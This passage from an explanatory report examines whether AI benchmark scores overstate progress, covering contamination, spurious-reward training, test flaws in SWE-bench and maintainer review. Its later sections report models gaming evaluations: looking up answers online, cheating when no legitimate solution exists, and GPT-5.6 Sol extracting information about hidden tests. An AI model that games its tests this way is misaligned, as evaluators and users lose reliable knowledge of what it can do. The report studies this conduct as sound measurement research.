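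Benchmark papers often supply little of this evidence. Bean and colleagues found that 53.4% of the papers they reviewed offered any evidence of construct validity, fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of their scoring. These figures are approximate, because reviewers who coded the same papers agreed only moderately and the review may have missed benchmarks that companies released outside conferences.

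### What the indices claim to measure

METR has a good defense against the criticism that its time horizon doesn't represent all work, because METR never claimed it does. It says an 8-hour time horizon doesn't mean AI can automate all jobs, partly because its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It also says the horizon is closer to what a new hire could do in 8 hours than to what an experienced employee could do.

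Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis make broader claims, although neither says its index represents all work. Epoch AI compares the ECI to an IQ test and says it is designed to capture a broad ability useful across many tasks. It acknowledges that developers can optimize for particular benchmarks, which would make the index overestimate some models. Artificial Analysis calls its Intelligence Index "a helpful synthesis of overall language model intelligence" and warns that it may not apply to every use, but says it is confident that no other existing metric is as useful for comparing models.

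These descriptions support comparisons between models better than they support statements about the pace of progress. But people also use the indices to measure pace. Epoch AI reports that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. These figures summarize results on the benchmarks in the index well. Anyone who infers from them that AI's usefulness at work is growing more than twice as fast is assuming that the composition gap is small.

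The Intelligence Index has become broader. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis gave 30% of the weight to agents, 30% to general abilities, 20% to coding and 20% to scientific reasoning. Version 5 gives 25% each to knowledge work, coding, science and general abilities. Tests and other programs now grade about 40% of the index on their own, and language models help grade much of the rest, including office projects and answers about long professional documents. The index therefore gives real weight to work like the advisory work in the invented example, which had zero weight there. But a model judge can misjudge quality, so part of the composition gap may turn into a proxy gap.

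The choice of weights can greatly change a single model's total. Raschka, an AI researcher who tracks the index, lists Mistral Large 4 at 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general abilities, for a total of 26.0. An index of only coding and science would give it about 16. The categories have different scales, so the model's scores in them can't be compared directly.

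Artificial Analysis also publishes indices for particular professions. It weights each capability by how often it appears in real tasks in the field, according to its *Capability Indexes Methodology*. This brings the index weights closer to the work shares, but the underlying benchmarks are still general. In the finance and accounting index, 30% of the weight goes to AA-Briefcase, whose simulated projects stand in for tasks such as building spreadsheets and running analyses. How much this reduces the composition gap depends on whether models improve as much at real financial work as they do at those projects.

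## Whether gains survive new problems in the same domain

A test-specific gain should be the easiest form of inflation to detect, because it disappears when models are tested on new problems of the same kind. But it is hard to find new problems that match the old ones in every other way. IFBench's constraints, for example, were harder as well as unfamiliar. Researchers have therefore also looked for indirect evidence, such as how models perform when they all get the same practice, or when the training reward contains no information about the right answer.

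### Giving every model the same practice

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) studied developers who use knowledge of a benchmark's tasks during training. For example, a developer might add question-and-answer material to the pretraining text or choose between data mixtures by their benchmark results. The researchers don't consider this cheating, unlike training on the test questions.

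The study predates the spread of RLVR. Its main comparison used 56 base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no later tuning. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues divided them at November 2023, around the time that technical reports began to mention such practices, and fitted this equation to their scores:

*A* = α × max(0, log *C* − *c*) + θ*N* + *r*.

Here *A* is accuracy, *C* is training compute, and *r* is the score expected from guessing. A model only guesses until it reaches a threshold *c*, after which accuracy rises with the logarithm of *C* at a rate α. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal training compute. That lead was 7 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge across many subjects, and 19 points on GSM8K.

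The researchers then trained all the models on the same data and retested them. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice examples from other benchmarks for MMLU, and about 600,000 examples of mathematical reasoning for GSM8K. The older models improved much more, and the newer models' remaining lead was small and not statistically significant on either test. The researchers also trained only some of the older models on this data, which gave those models a lead much like the original one. Training both groups further on the data removed that lead.

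Memorized test questions don't seem to explain the MMLU result. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, the usual grader takes whichever answer the model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question, without listing the options in the prompt. Newer models had no clear lead under this method, but had a large one when the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple choice. Testing MMLU without listing the options removed the lead there. Newer models were apparently better at choosing among lettered options, but didn't necessarily have more knowledge.

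Practice on similar questions inflates MMLU scores, because people use the test to measure knowledge. GSM8K is less clear, since practising word problems is a normal way to learn to solve them. If older models catch up after the same practice, that practice explains the newer models' lead, but both groups may still have gained a real skill.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also measured how much newer models had raised the best accuracy at each level of training compute. Giving all the models equal practice reduced that improvement to about a sixth of its original size. The result concerns progress per unit of compute, and models trained with more compute still did better after the adjustment. The measure also leaves out the lower cost of running a smaller model. Llama 3 8B closely matched Llama 2 70B, which took a similar amount of compute to train but is far more expensive to run.

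The pattern also held on five more benchmarks and for 36 instruction-tuned and chat models. Repeating the experiment on the leading models of 2026 would be harder, because it requires access to the models' parameters and enough practice material for each task. The researchers warn that proprietary training data could be difficult to correct for. They measured an earlier generation of models, so task practice could account for a larger or smaller share of current scores.

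### Rewards that contain no information

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) raised doubts about gains from RLVR. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, using GRPO with randomly assigned rewards, and its accuracy on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, rose by 21.4 points. Rewarding correct answers raised accuracy by 29.1 points, and rewarding incorrect answers raised it by about 24.

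Rewards assigned by coin flip carry no information about which answers are right, so the improvement must have come from something the model already had. Shao and colleagues traced the improvement to GRPO's limit on how far an update should move a token's probability. Random pushes up and down would otherwise cancel out on average, but under the limit, a token whose probability has risen too far stops receiving upward pushes and still receives downward ones. The opposite happens to a token whose probability has fallen too far.

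*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the effect with a 20% limit on changes to a token's probability. A token that starts at 0.50 has limits of 0.40 and 0.60, and training on random rewards keeps it near that range. A token that starts at 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach. The upper limit therefore never corrects an increase, and the bias is only upward. On this account, training on random rewards makes a model's already likely outputs more likely.

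One such habit in Qwen2.5-Math was writing code as part of its reasoning, without running it. The share of answers that used code rose from 65% to over 90% during training with spurious rewards. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 often gained nothing from these rewards, which Shao and colleagues attribute to differences in what the models had learned during pretraining.

Wu and colleagues proposed that Qwen had also memorized test problems. They gave models the first 60% of each problem and counted how often a model reproduced the rest word for word.

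| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% |

Qwen also correctly answered 53.6% of the shortened MATH-500 problems. One problem asks how many integers *n* > 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect *n*th power. Given only "For how many positive integers *n* > 1 is", a related Qwen model completed the question and answered it correctly. The number 2²⁴ can't be inferred from those words, so the problem was almost certainly in the model's training data.

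### Testing the memory explanation

Evidence that Qwen had seen the questions doesn't prove that random rewards worked by making it recall the answers. To test this, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates random arithmetic expressions with up to 20 steps. They trained on 700 expressions of a given length and kept 300 for validation. The reward gave partial credit for close answers because the correct answers are long decimals that the model seldom gets exactly right.

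With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and eventually beat the original model's best of 16 attempts. Random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse. These results are evidence for RLVR as well as against spurious rewards, because the gains from correct rewards carried over to expressions the model could not have memorized.

The experiment is less decisive about the role of memory. Long arithmetic differs from competition mathematics in many ways besides being new. Wu and colleagues report that a typical token probability in the 10-step problems was about 0.5, a level at which the limit on updates has little net effect. Random rewards might therefore have failed there even if memory had played no part in the MATH-500 gains. New competition problems are a closer comparison, and Gupta and Joshi report that the gains from spurious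 rewards largely disappear on AIME 2025. This result favours the memory explanation, although AIME 2025 has only 30 problems.

Part of the gain may have come from underestimating the original models' scores. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025), in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, examined seven popular papers, including *Spurious Rewards*. They found that most had reported much lower scores for the original models than official or standardized evaluations gave. In quite a few cases, the trained model did worse than the original model when measured properly. They suggest causes such as unsuitable prompts, sampling settings and answer extraction.

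Wu and colleagues found a similar problem with the chat template, the standard formatting that marks a user's question and the model's reply. Qwen's base models had not been trained on it, and using it greatly lowered their scores. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain from training only restored the score it had without the template.

*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, from the same team as *Spurious Rewards*, describes an irrelevant prompt that improved the same model's MATH-500 result by 19.4% over Qwen's default prompt, without any training. If changing the prompt raises the score nearly as much as a training run does, the run may have taught the model little beyond how to respond in the test's format. Such a gain would still be specific to the test, but it wouldn't depend on remembering the questions.

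Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute both leading explanations. They argue mathematically that the limit on updates provides no meaningful learning signal and mainly makes the model's outputs less varied. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ, which they take as evidence that contamination alone can't explain the effect. QwQ is a weak counterexample because it comes from the same developer as Qwen. Llama is a better one because it showed little sign of having memorized MATH-500, but the result conflicts with those of Shao and Wu. Chen and colleagues also cite work by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards didn't reliably help and sometimes did harm.

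Later research has not settled the matter. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks inside the models for the mechanism that retrieves memorized answers, but it classifies a question as leaked if a model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, a pattern that real learning would also produce. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open.

Whichever explanation is right, correct rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by only 7.7 points more than random rewards did, so most of the reported gain is not evidence that the model learned from accurate grading. This is a serious problem for RLVR research, which relies heavily on Qwen models.

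### Unequal attempts and fewer refusals

In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that RLVR works, but that claims of better reasoning should count as provisional until researchers rule out contamination and two other sources of error.

A comparison can show a false gain if the trained model gets more attempts at each problem than the original. Some papers count a problem as solved if any of several attempts succeeds, a measure called pass@*k*, where *k* is the number of attempts. If a model has an independent 30% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 94% chance of solving it at least once in 8 attempts. Comparing the trained model's pass@8 with the original's pass@1 would therefore show a rise from 30% to 94% on that problem even if training had done nothing.

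Tu and colleagues retested several well-known models with the same grader and sampling budget, averaging scores over 32 single attempts per problem. Open-RS3-1.5B had the largest discrepancy, falling from a reported 46.7% on AIME 2024 to 30.9%. Of the 14 reported scores in their comparison, 8 were too high and 6 were too low, and the average overstatement was 2.2 points. On AIME 2024 alone it was 5.2 points, with 6 of 7 scores too high. One AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, and Tu and colleagues estimate that random variation and sampling settings can shift a score by 3 to 5 points.

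These figures cover only the trained models' final scores, so they don't show how much of each model's gain was lost. Measuring that would require retesting the starting models in the same way. Tu and colleagues cite studies in which the starting model narrows or closes the gap when it gets as many attempts as the trained one. Those studies suggest that RLVR often makes a model better at finding solutions it could already reach with more attempts. This is still useful if it holds on new problems, since most people ask a question once and don't have a grader to pick the best of 64 answers.

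The other source of error is a change in how often a model declines to answer. An exact-match grader gives 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so guessing can't lower the score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers 500 of 1,000 questions and gets 100 right. After training it answers all of them, still getting 100 right from the first 500 and 40 from the rest. Its score rises from 10% to 14%, but it now gives 860 wrong answers instead of 400.

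To separate the two effects, Tu and colleagues compared accuracy on factual questions that all the models in a group had attempted.

| Model | Questions not attempted | Accuracy on shared questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 2,492 | 17.4% |
| The same size, trained to imitate reasoning | 76 | 17.5% |
| The same size, trained with reinforcement learning | 63 | 17.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 480 | 27.5% |
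| DeepSeek-R1 | 81 | 34.6% |

The 32-billion-parameter models began attempting far more questions without becoming more accurate on the shared ones. Imitation alone had almost the same effect, so this comparison doesn't support blaming RLVR in particular. DeepSeek-R1 did improve on the shared questions, and its stated confidence matched its accuracy better than DeepSeek-V3's did. New questions would not expose a gain that comes from guessing, because a model that guesses more will guess more on them too. To detect such a gain, a benchmark has to report unanswered questions separately or penalize wrong answers.

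Tu and colleagues repeated the contamination test, showing models only 80% of each problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 58.0% of MATH-500 correctly and none of AIME 2025. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Qwen models had no consistent advantage over Llama at completing the text. A general ability to complete questions therefore doesn't explain Qwen's results on MATH-500. The newer Qwen3-14B-Base answered 58.2% of the shortened MATH-500 problems, so the contamination didn't end with the 2.5 series.

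### Old and new versions of Terminal-Bench

Developers can check their own training data for overlap with a test. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, looking for identical passages, near duplicates and similar meanings. The test items include three versions of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents. Comparing meanings is important because, as *BAITBENCH* (2026) notes, paraphrased test items can get past a search for matching text. But removing copies doesn't remove the effect of practising the same kind of task.

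A newer version of the benchmark can help reveal that effect. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), which announces a coding model, gives scores for seven models on two versions of Terminal-Bench.

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminal-Bench 4 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-2 | 92.8% | 27.3% | 65.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 91.4% | 55.8% | 35.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.9% | 57.9% | 32.0 |
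| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.8% | 37.3% | 51.5 |
| Grok 4.6 | 88.4% | 20.3% | 68.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 88.3% | 21.5% | 66.8 |
| SWE-1.7 | 81.5% | 7.6% | 73.9 |

All seven models scored lower on version 4, but this is weak evidence of inflation because any harder test would lower scores. The change in the gaps between models is more informative. SWE-2 was 1.4 points ahead of Fable 5.1 on the older version and 28.5 points behind on version 4. If version 4 were just a harder test of the same ability, we would expect the two models to rank in the same order on both versions, apart from random variation.

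Converting the scores to odds gives a rough measure of the discrepancy. On version 4, Fable's odds of success are 0.558 ÷ 0.442 = 1.26 and SWE-2's are 0.273 ÷ 0.727 = 0.38, so Fable's are about 3.4 times as high. If the same ratio held on version 2.1, where Fable's odds are 10.6, SWE-2's odds would be about 3.2, or a score of 76%, but it scored 92.8%.

Every model that did worse than Fable on version 4, including SWE-2, did better than predicted on version 2.1. The same calculation predicts 70% for Kimi K3, which scored 88.3%, and 41% for SWE-1.7, which scored 81.5%. Either these five models from four developers had all practised more than Fable on tasks like those in version 2.1, or the assumption of a constant ratio is wrong. Saturation could make it wrong, because models of very different ability will all score around 90% if most of the older tasks are easy for all of them and a few are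 nearly impossible or faulty.

The gap may have other causes. If the newer tasks take longer, they may require persistence and planning that the older ones didn't, and a fixed limit on time or computing would hurt some models more than others. Cognition's training reward may also contribute. It is *S* − λ*C*, where *S* is 1 for success and 0 for failure, *C* is the cost of the attempt, and λ depends on the chosen level of effort. A model trained to limit *C* might stop too early on a very long task.

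SWE-2 isn't generally weaker than Fable at coding, at least on the other benchmarks that Cognition reports. It scored 50.0% against Fable's 50.9% on FrontierCode, which is Cognition's own benchmark, and 73.0% against 67.4% on DeepSWE. All of these figures come from Cognition, which sells SWE-2, although the Terminal-Bench 4 result is unfavorable to the model.

The cleanest comparison in the table is between SWE-2 and Kimi K3, because Cognition made SWE-2 by giving K3 more reinforcement learning. That training added 4.5 points on version 2.1 and 5.8 on version 4, so the improvement carried over to the newer test. Most of SWE-2's deficit to Fable on version 4 came from K3, which was already 34.3 points behind. K3 had also been through extensive reinforcement learning for coding agents, so specialization during that earlier training could still explain the deficit.

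To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to write new tasks that match version 2.1 in length and difficulty, then run all the models on both versions at several computing budgets. If SWE-2 lost its lead on the matched tasks, that would be strong evidence that its gain was specific to the test. If it fell behind only on long tasks, the older scores would be accurate for the short tasks they cover.

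### Private problems and open ones

The best evidence that gains survive on unfamiliar problems comes from advanced mathematics. Epoch AI's FrontierMath consists mainly of unpublished problems written by mathematicians, with answers that a program can check. Tier 4 contains the hardest. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, scored 97.6% on a corrected version, as QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

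The two figures come from different sets of problems. Epoch AI corrected the benchmark in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems, and Tier 4 went from 50 problems to 43. Wrong answer keys would have lowered the earlier score, but not enough to matter much. Even if 42% of Tier 4 had been impossible to answer correctly, a score of 5% on the whole set would be only about 9% on the rest. More computing per problem could also explain some of the rise, though the system would still have to find the answers.

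OpenAI's access to the problems is a more serious concern. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has had access to many of its problems and solutions, though Epoch AI has withheld others. Leaked answers could explain a moderate score, but they don't explain a nearly perfect one well. A model that scores 97.6% on 43 problems has missed about one, so it must have solved nearly all the problems Epoch AI withheld. OpenAI could still have trained the model on problems similar to the ones it had seen, but if that training lets the model solve original research-level problems, the model has learned much of what the benchmark is meant to measure.

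Open problems rule out memorized answers more directly. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, many still unsolved. Epoch AI tried GPT-6 Astra on 68 of the unsolved ones with a fixed budget, and it solved 2. Those solutions could not have been in an answer key, although a proof might exist unnoticed in a paper on another subject.

The two solutions to Erdős problems show that the model can sometimes go beyond known results, but its success rate was only 3%. This is consistent with its score on FrontierMath, where every problem has a known solution. The Erdős problems are on the list because everyone who tried them failed, so we would expect a low rate even from a very strong mathematician.

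## Code that passes the tests and code that is usable

New problems can expose a test-specific gain, but finding a proxy gap requires someone to examine the work itself. Software is a good place to look for one because developers routinely run automatic tests on code and have other people read it before it goes into use.

### How SWE-bench grades a patch

SWE-bench takes its tasks from past repairs to 12 open-source Python projects. Each repair was submitted as a pull request, a proposed change that the project's maintainers review before merging it into the main code. SWE-bench grades a model's change, called a patch, with the tests that came with that pull request. The model doesn't see these tests, and its patch has to pass all of them, both fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass.

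These tests were written to check one particular repair, so they may depend on details that an equally good repair would not share. They also miss problems that a maintainer would notice only by reading the code, such as a confusing structure or a missing explanation.

When SWE-bench appeared in 2023, the best model resolved 1.96% of its issues. Some tasks were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500 for SWE-bench Verified. By February 2026, the best score on that set was 80.9%. Removing unfair tasks raised scores, but it can't account for most of the increase.

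### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

Progress had slowed by then, with the best score rising only 6 points in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the models or the benchmark explained the slowdown. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and OpenAI found serious flaws in 59.4% of them.

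The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that required one particular implementation. For example, the tests for one task import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the issue, so a model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that wasn't in the task description. One human pull request had fixed three bugs, and the tests covered all three, but the task described only one. The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

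About 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark, are flawed. If they were all impossible, the highest score a model could get without inside knowledge would be 83.6%, less than 3 points above the best score at the time. OpenAI describes them as extremely difficult or impossible, so this isn't a strict limit, but it suggests that scores were levelling off partly because of the tests.

OpenAI also found evidence of leaks, which raise scores. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one, the tests required a parameter that the issue didn't clearly specify, and in its reasoning the model correctly recalled the software version that introduced it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models about the benchmark, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each reproduced parts of the original fix or the task description for at least some tasks.

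OpenAI concluded that higher scores on the benchmark no longer reflected meaningful gains in real software development, and stopped reporting them. The evidence supports this conclusion for small differences between leading models. If all 31 suspicious successes depended on leaked knowledge, they added 6.2 points, about as much as the best score had risen in six months. But OpenAI did not estimate how much memorization contributed to the much larger rise since 2023.

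### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark from Scale AI with longer and more realistic tasks. When the benchmark launched, Scale AI's research group, Scale Labs, reported scores of 23.3% for GPT-5 and 23.1% for Claude Opus 4.1, while most top models scored above 70% on SWE-bench Verified. Eight months later, the best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks was 80.3%.

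In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit in which an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated each one, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Engineers who reviewed the same tasks in groups of five judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

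Most of the flaws cause correct work to fail. These are tests that are too strict, prompts that omit requirements, and prompts that point to the wrong behaviour. Low-coverage tests, however, check too little and let incomplete work pass. Low coverage was the main problem in 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks according to the agent-assisted review, and in 9.4% according to the engineers.

These figures imply that the best model, which scored 80.3%, passed at least 26 tasks that the reviewers considered unfair. Leaving out the low-coverage tasks, the two reviews found about 170 and 180 tasks on which correct work could fail. That leaves at most 561 tasks without such a flaw, but a score of 80.3% means about 587 passes. The model may have guessed unstated requirements from the surrounding code, which is a real skill, or it may have known the answers. The reviewers may also have been too quick to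 call a task broken.

Leaks can also happen during the test, if the model's copy of a project includes later versions that contain the human solution. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes a run that blocked access to these later versions and to GitHub, but warns that stronger models may find other ways around the test. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes similar precautions in the organization's own runs of the older benchmark.

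On 22 September 2026, Scale Labs announced a second version of SWE-bench Pro, which it called cleaner and harder to game. It acknowledged that benchmarks built from open-source issues have real limitations, but saw those limitations as a reason to revise SWE-bench Pro rather than retire it. Two weeks later, it released the software Scale uses to build its reinforcement learning environments. Scale therefore maintains a leading test of coding agents and also builds environments for training them.

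### How grading errors affect a trend

Whether such errors inflate progress depends on how they change over time. Let *q* be the share of a model's patches that are usable, *a* the probability that a usable patch passes the tests, and *b* the probability that an unusable one does. Then

score = *aq* + *b*(1 − *q*) = *b* + (*a* − *b*)*q*.

The difference *a* − *b* is *J*, which also governs how well a model learns from an imperfect grader. If *a* and *b* stay constant, the measured gain is *J* times the true gain, and since *J* can't exceed 1, the benchmark never overstates progress.

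Suppose *a* is 0.9, *b* is 0.3, and the usable share rises from 20% to 50%. The score then rises from 42% to 60%. Both scores overstate the usable share, but the measured gain of 18 points understates the true gain of 30. If *b* also rises to 0.6, the final score is 75%, and the measured gain of 33 points overstates the true gain.

A grader with weak tests makes progress look greater than it is only if unusable patches become more likely to pass, or usable ones less likely to fail. Unusable patches can become more likely to pass because models learn to exploit weak tests, or because patches that used to be completely wrong now work correctly but are too badly written for a maintainer to accept. People have to read the patches to tell which is happening.

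### METR's first review

METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes a small trial in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken human maintainers an average of 1.3 hours each. The model's patches passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time, plus or minus 19 percentage points. METR's staff then read 15 patches and judged that none could be merged without further work.

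Only four of those 15 patches had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor or missing documentation, three had formatting problems, and one failed to do what the task asked. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a patch that had passed, about a third of the time the whole task had originally taken.

Only four patches passed the tests, so although none was accepted, the true acceptance rate could be as high as about one half. The reviewers were not the projects' maintainers, and both projects have unusually high standards. METR chose issues whose human solutions came with good tests, so the trial doesn't cover work that programmers leave untested.

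### Whether maintainers would merge the patches

For the larger study in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 patches for 95 issues in SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from GPT-5 and four versions of Claude, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

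The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written a patch. They worked on GitHub as usual but without their normal automatic checks, so METR told them the patches had passed a set of tests. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models.

Maintainers can disagree about what good code is, so METR included 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR divided each model's merge rate by this baseline, so a model whose patches the maintainers would merge for 34% of issues gets an adjusted rate of 50%. If some maintainers recognized the old patches, the baseline may be too high and the adjusted rates too low.

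METR's counts imply that the five models passed the tests on about 56% of issues on average. The average merge rate was about 21%, or 34.9 points lower. After the adjustment, the gap was 24.2 points, so maintainers would still reject roughly half of the patches that passed. Their main reasons were poor code quality, damage to other parts of the project, and failure to fix the issue. Better tests could therefore have caught some of these faults, but others are hard to express as a test.

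The tests seldom rejected valid patches. METR had the maintainers look at 31 patches that had failed, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. OpenAI's audit found overly strict tests more often, but it deliberately examined problems that a strong model kept failing, where such tests would be concentrated.

The gap has a large effect on time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% chance of passing the automatic grader on issues that take a person about 50 minutes, but it had the same chance of getting the maintainers' approval only on issues that take about 8 minutes. Both figures involve extrapolation because most issues in the benchmark take a similar amount of time, but METR considers the difference in level its most robust result from that analysis.

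### Whether the gap is growing

The evidence that test scores exaggerate the rate of progress is much weaker. Adjusted merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5, so the difference could be due to chance. When METR included only models that were the best available at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. On scikit-learn's issues, the merge rate rose faster than the test score.

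The reasons for rejection are more informative than the overall trend. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than its predecessor, but more of its passing patches failed to fix the issue, as we would expect if models were improving more at passing tests than at the work itself. With Claude Opus 4, many patches that would previously have failed the tests were rejected only for poor code quality. This increases *b* in the formula even though the patches are better. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly in code quality, which the tests don't measure.

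METR suggested in its first review that RLVR might make models better at work that programs can grade than at work they can't, but neither study tests this. A model never trained on unit tests could also write working code that a maintainer dislikes. To isolate the effect of training, researchers would have to compare the same model before and after training, as Yoon and colleagues did when they found that training on instruction checks lowered response quality.

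METR also doesn't claim that the models couldn't write acceptable patches. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors usually revise their work after a review. Better instructions might have fixed many of the problems. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so the gap could be smaller or larger for 2026 models.

### How reward hacking reaches evaluations

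A clumsy patch that a maintainer rejects is usually an honest attempt at the task. In reward hacking, the model passes by exploiting the test or the environment it runs in, and the score may be no evidence of whether the model could do the task.

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to exploit loopholes, and the model can then do the same in an evaluation that has the same kind of files, tools and grader as its training. NIST, the US standards institute, raised this concern in November 2025 and noted that agents are especially hard to test because they can run code and sometimes search the internet.

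Under NIST's definition, a model cheats when it solves a task in a way the evaluator didn't intend, whether or not it broke an explicit rule or understood what people expected. That is the right definition for measurement, because an unintended solution makes the score misleading either way. Unintended solutions also make comparisons unfair, since a model that works as the evaluator intended can rank below one that doesn't.

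The size of the effect varies. Scale AI found that models were looking up benchmark answers online, and that blocking one site that hosted many of them lowered performance by about 15%. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic changed the tasks in common benchmarks so that no legitimate solution existed and a model could pass only by cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally did so more often, according to NIST. If that pattern holds on ordinary tasks, cheating increases *b* over time and therefore inflates apparent progress as well as individual scores.

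### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but cheating made this measure, one of the best-known for AI progress, nearly unusable. METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In some attempts, the model extracted information about hidden tests. The estimate varied greatly depending on how METR counted the attempts that involved cheating.

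| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | – |

A model's measured success rate can depend on how the evaluator counts cheating. Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at a task, of which 4 succeed honestly, 10 involve cheating and 6 fail. Its success rate is 20% (4 out of 20) if cheating counts as failure, 40% (4 out of 10) if the evaluator excludes the attempts that involve cheating, and 70% (14 out of 20) if cheating counts as success.

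Counting cheating as failure assumes the model would never have succeeded honestly on the attempts where it cheated, so it may underestimate what the model can do. Excluding those attempts assumes the model would have done as well on them as on the others, which is doubtful if models cheat most on hard tasks. Excluding them also left METR with no data for several of its longest tasks. Counting cheating as success gives the score that a grading program would have produced if nobody had checked for cheating.

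METR doesn't regard any of the three estimates as a robust measurement. The lowest puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes. The highest is implausible because METR judged, from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones. Some of those scores came from OpenAI, which could also review METR's post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

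Even the standard method depends on detecting the cheating, because any cheating attempt that METR missed would count as a success and raise the 11.3-hour estimate. METR also thinks the wording of its prompts and instructions affects how often models cheat, so the rate isn't a fixed property of the model.

### More code and a few more releases

Data on working programmers avoid these problems in one respect, since programmers have practical reasons not to keep code that doesn't work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, and compared how their output changed.

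One study distinguishes three generations of coding tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone on an assigned task. Autocomplete raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by about 40%. Adding the first kind of agent brought the increase to about 140%, and adding the second brought it to 180%. But the effect shrinks at each stage between writing code and releasing software.

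| Measure of output | Level after adopting all three kinds of tool (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues suggest that the results in this table arise because people still have to review AI-written code and prepare the release. The results therefore don't prove that most of the code is useless. In their model, each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, which is low enough that extra code is a poor substitute for human effort.

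A simplified version with one stage and equal weights shows how strong the effect can be. If *X* is the amount of code, *H* is human effort and both start at 1, output is

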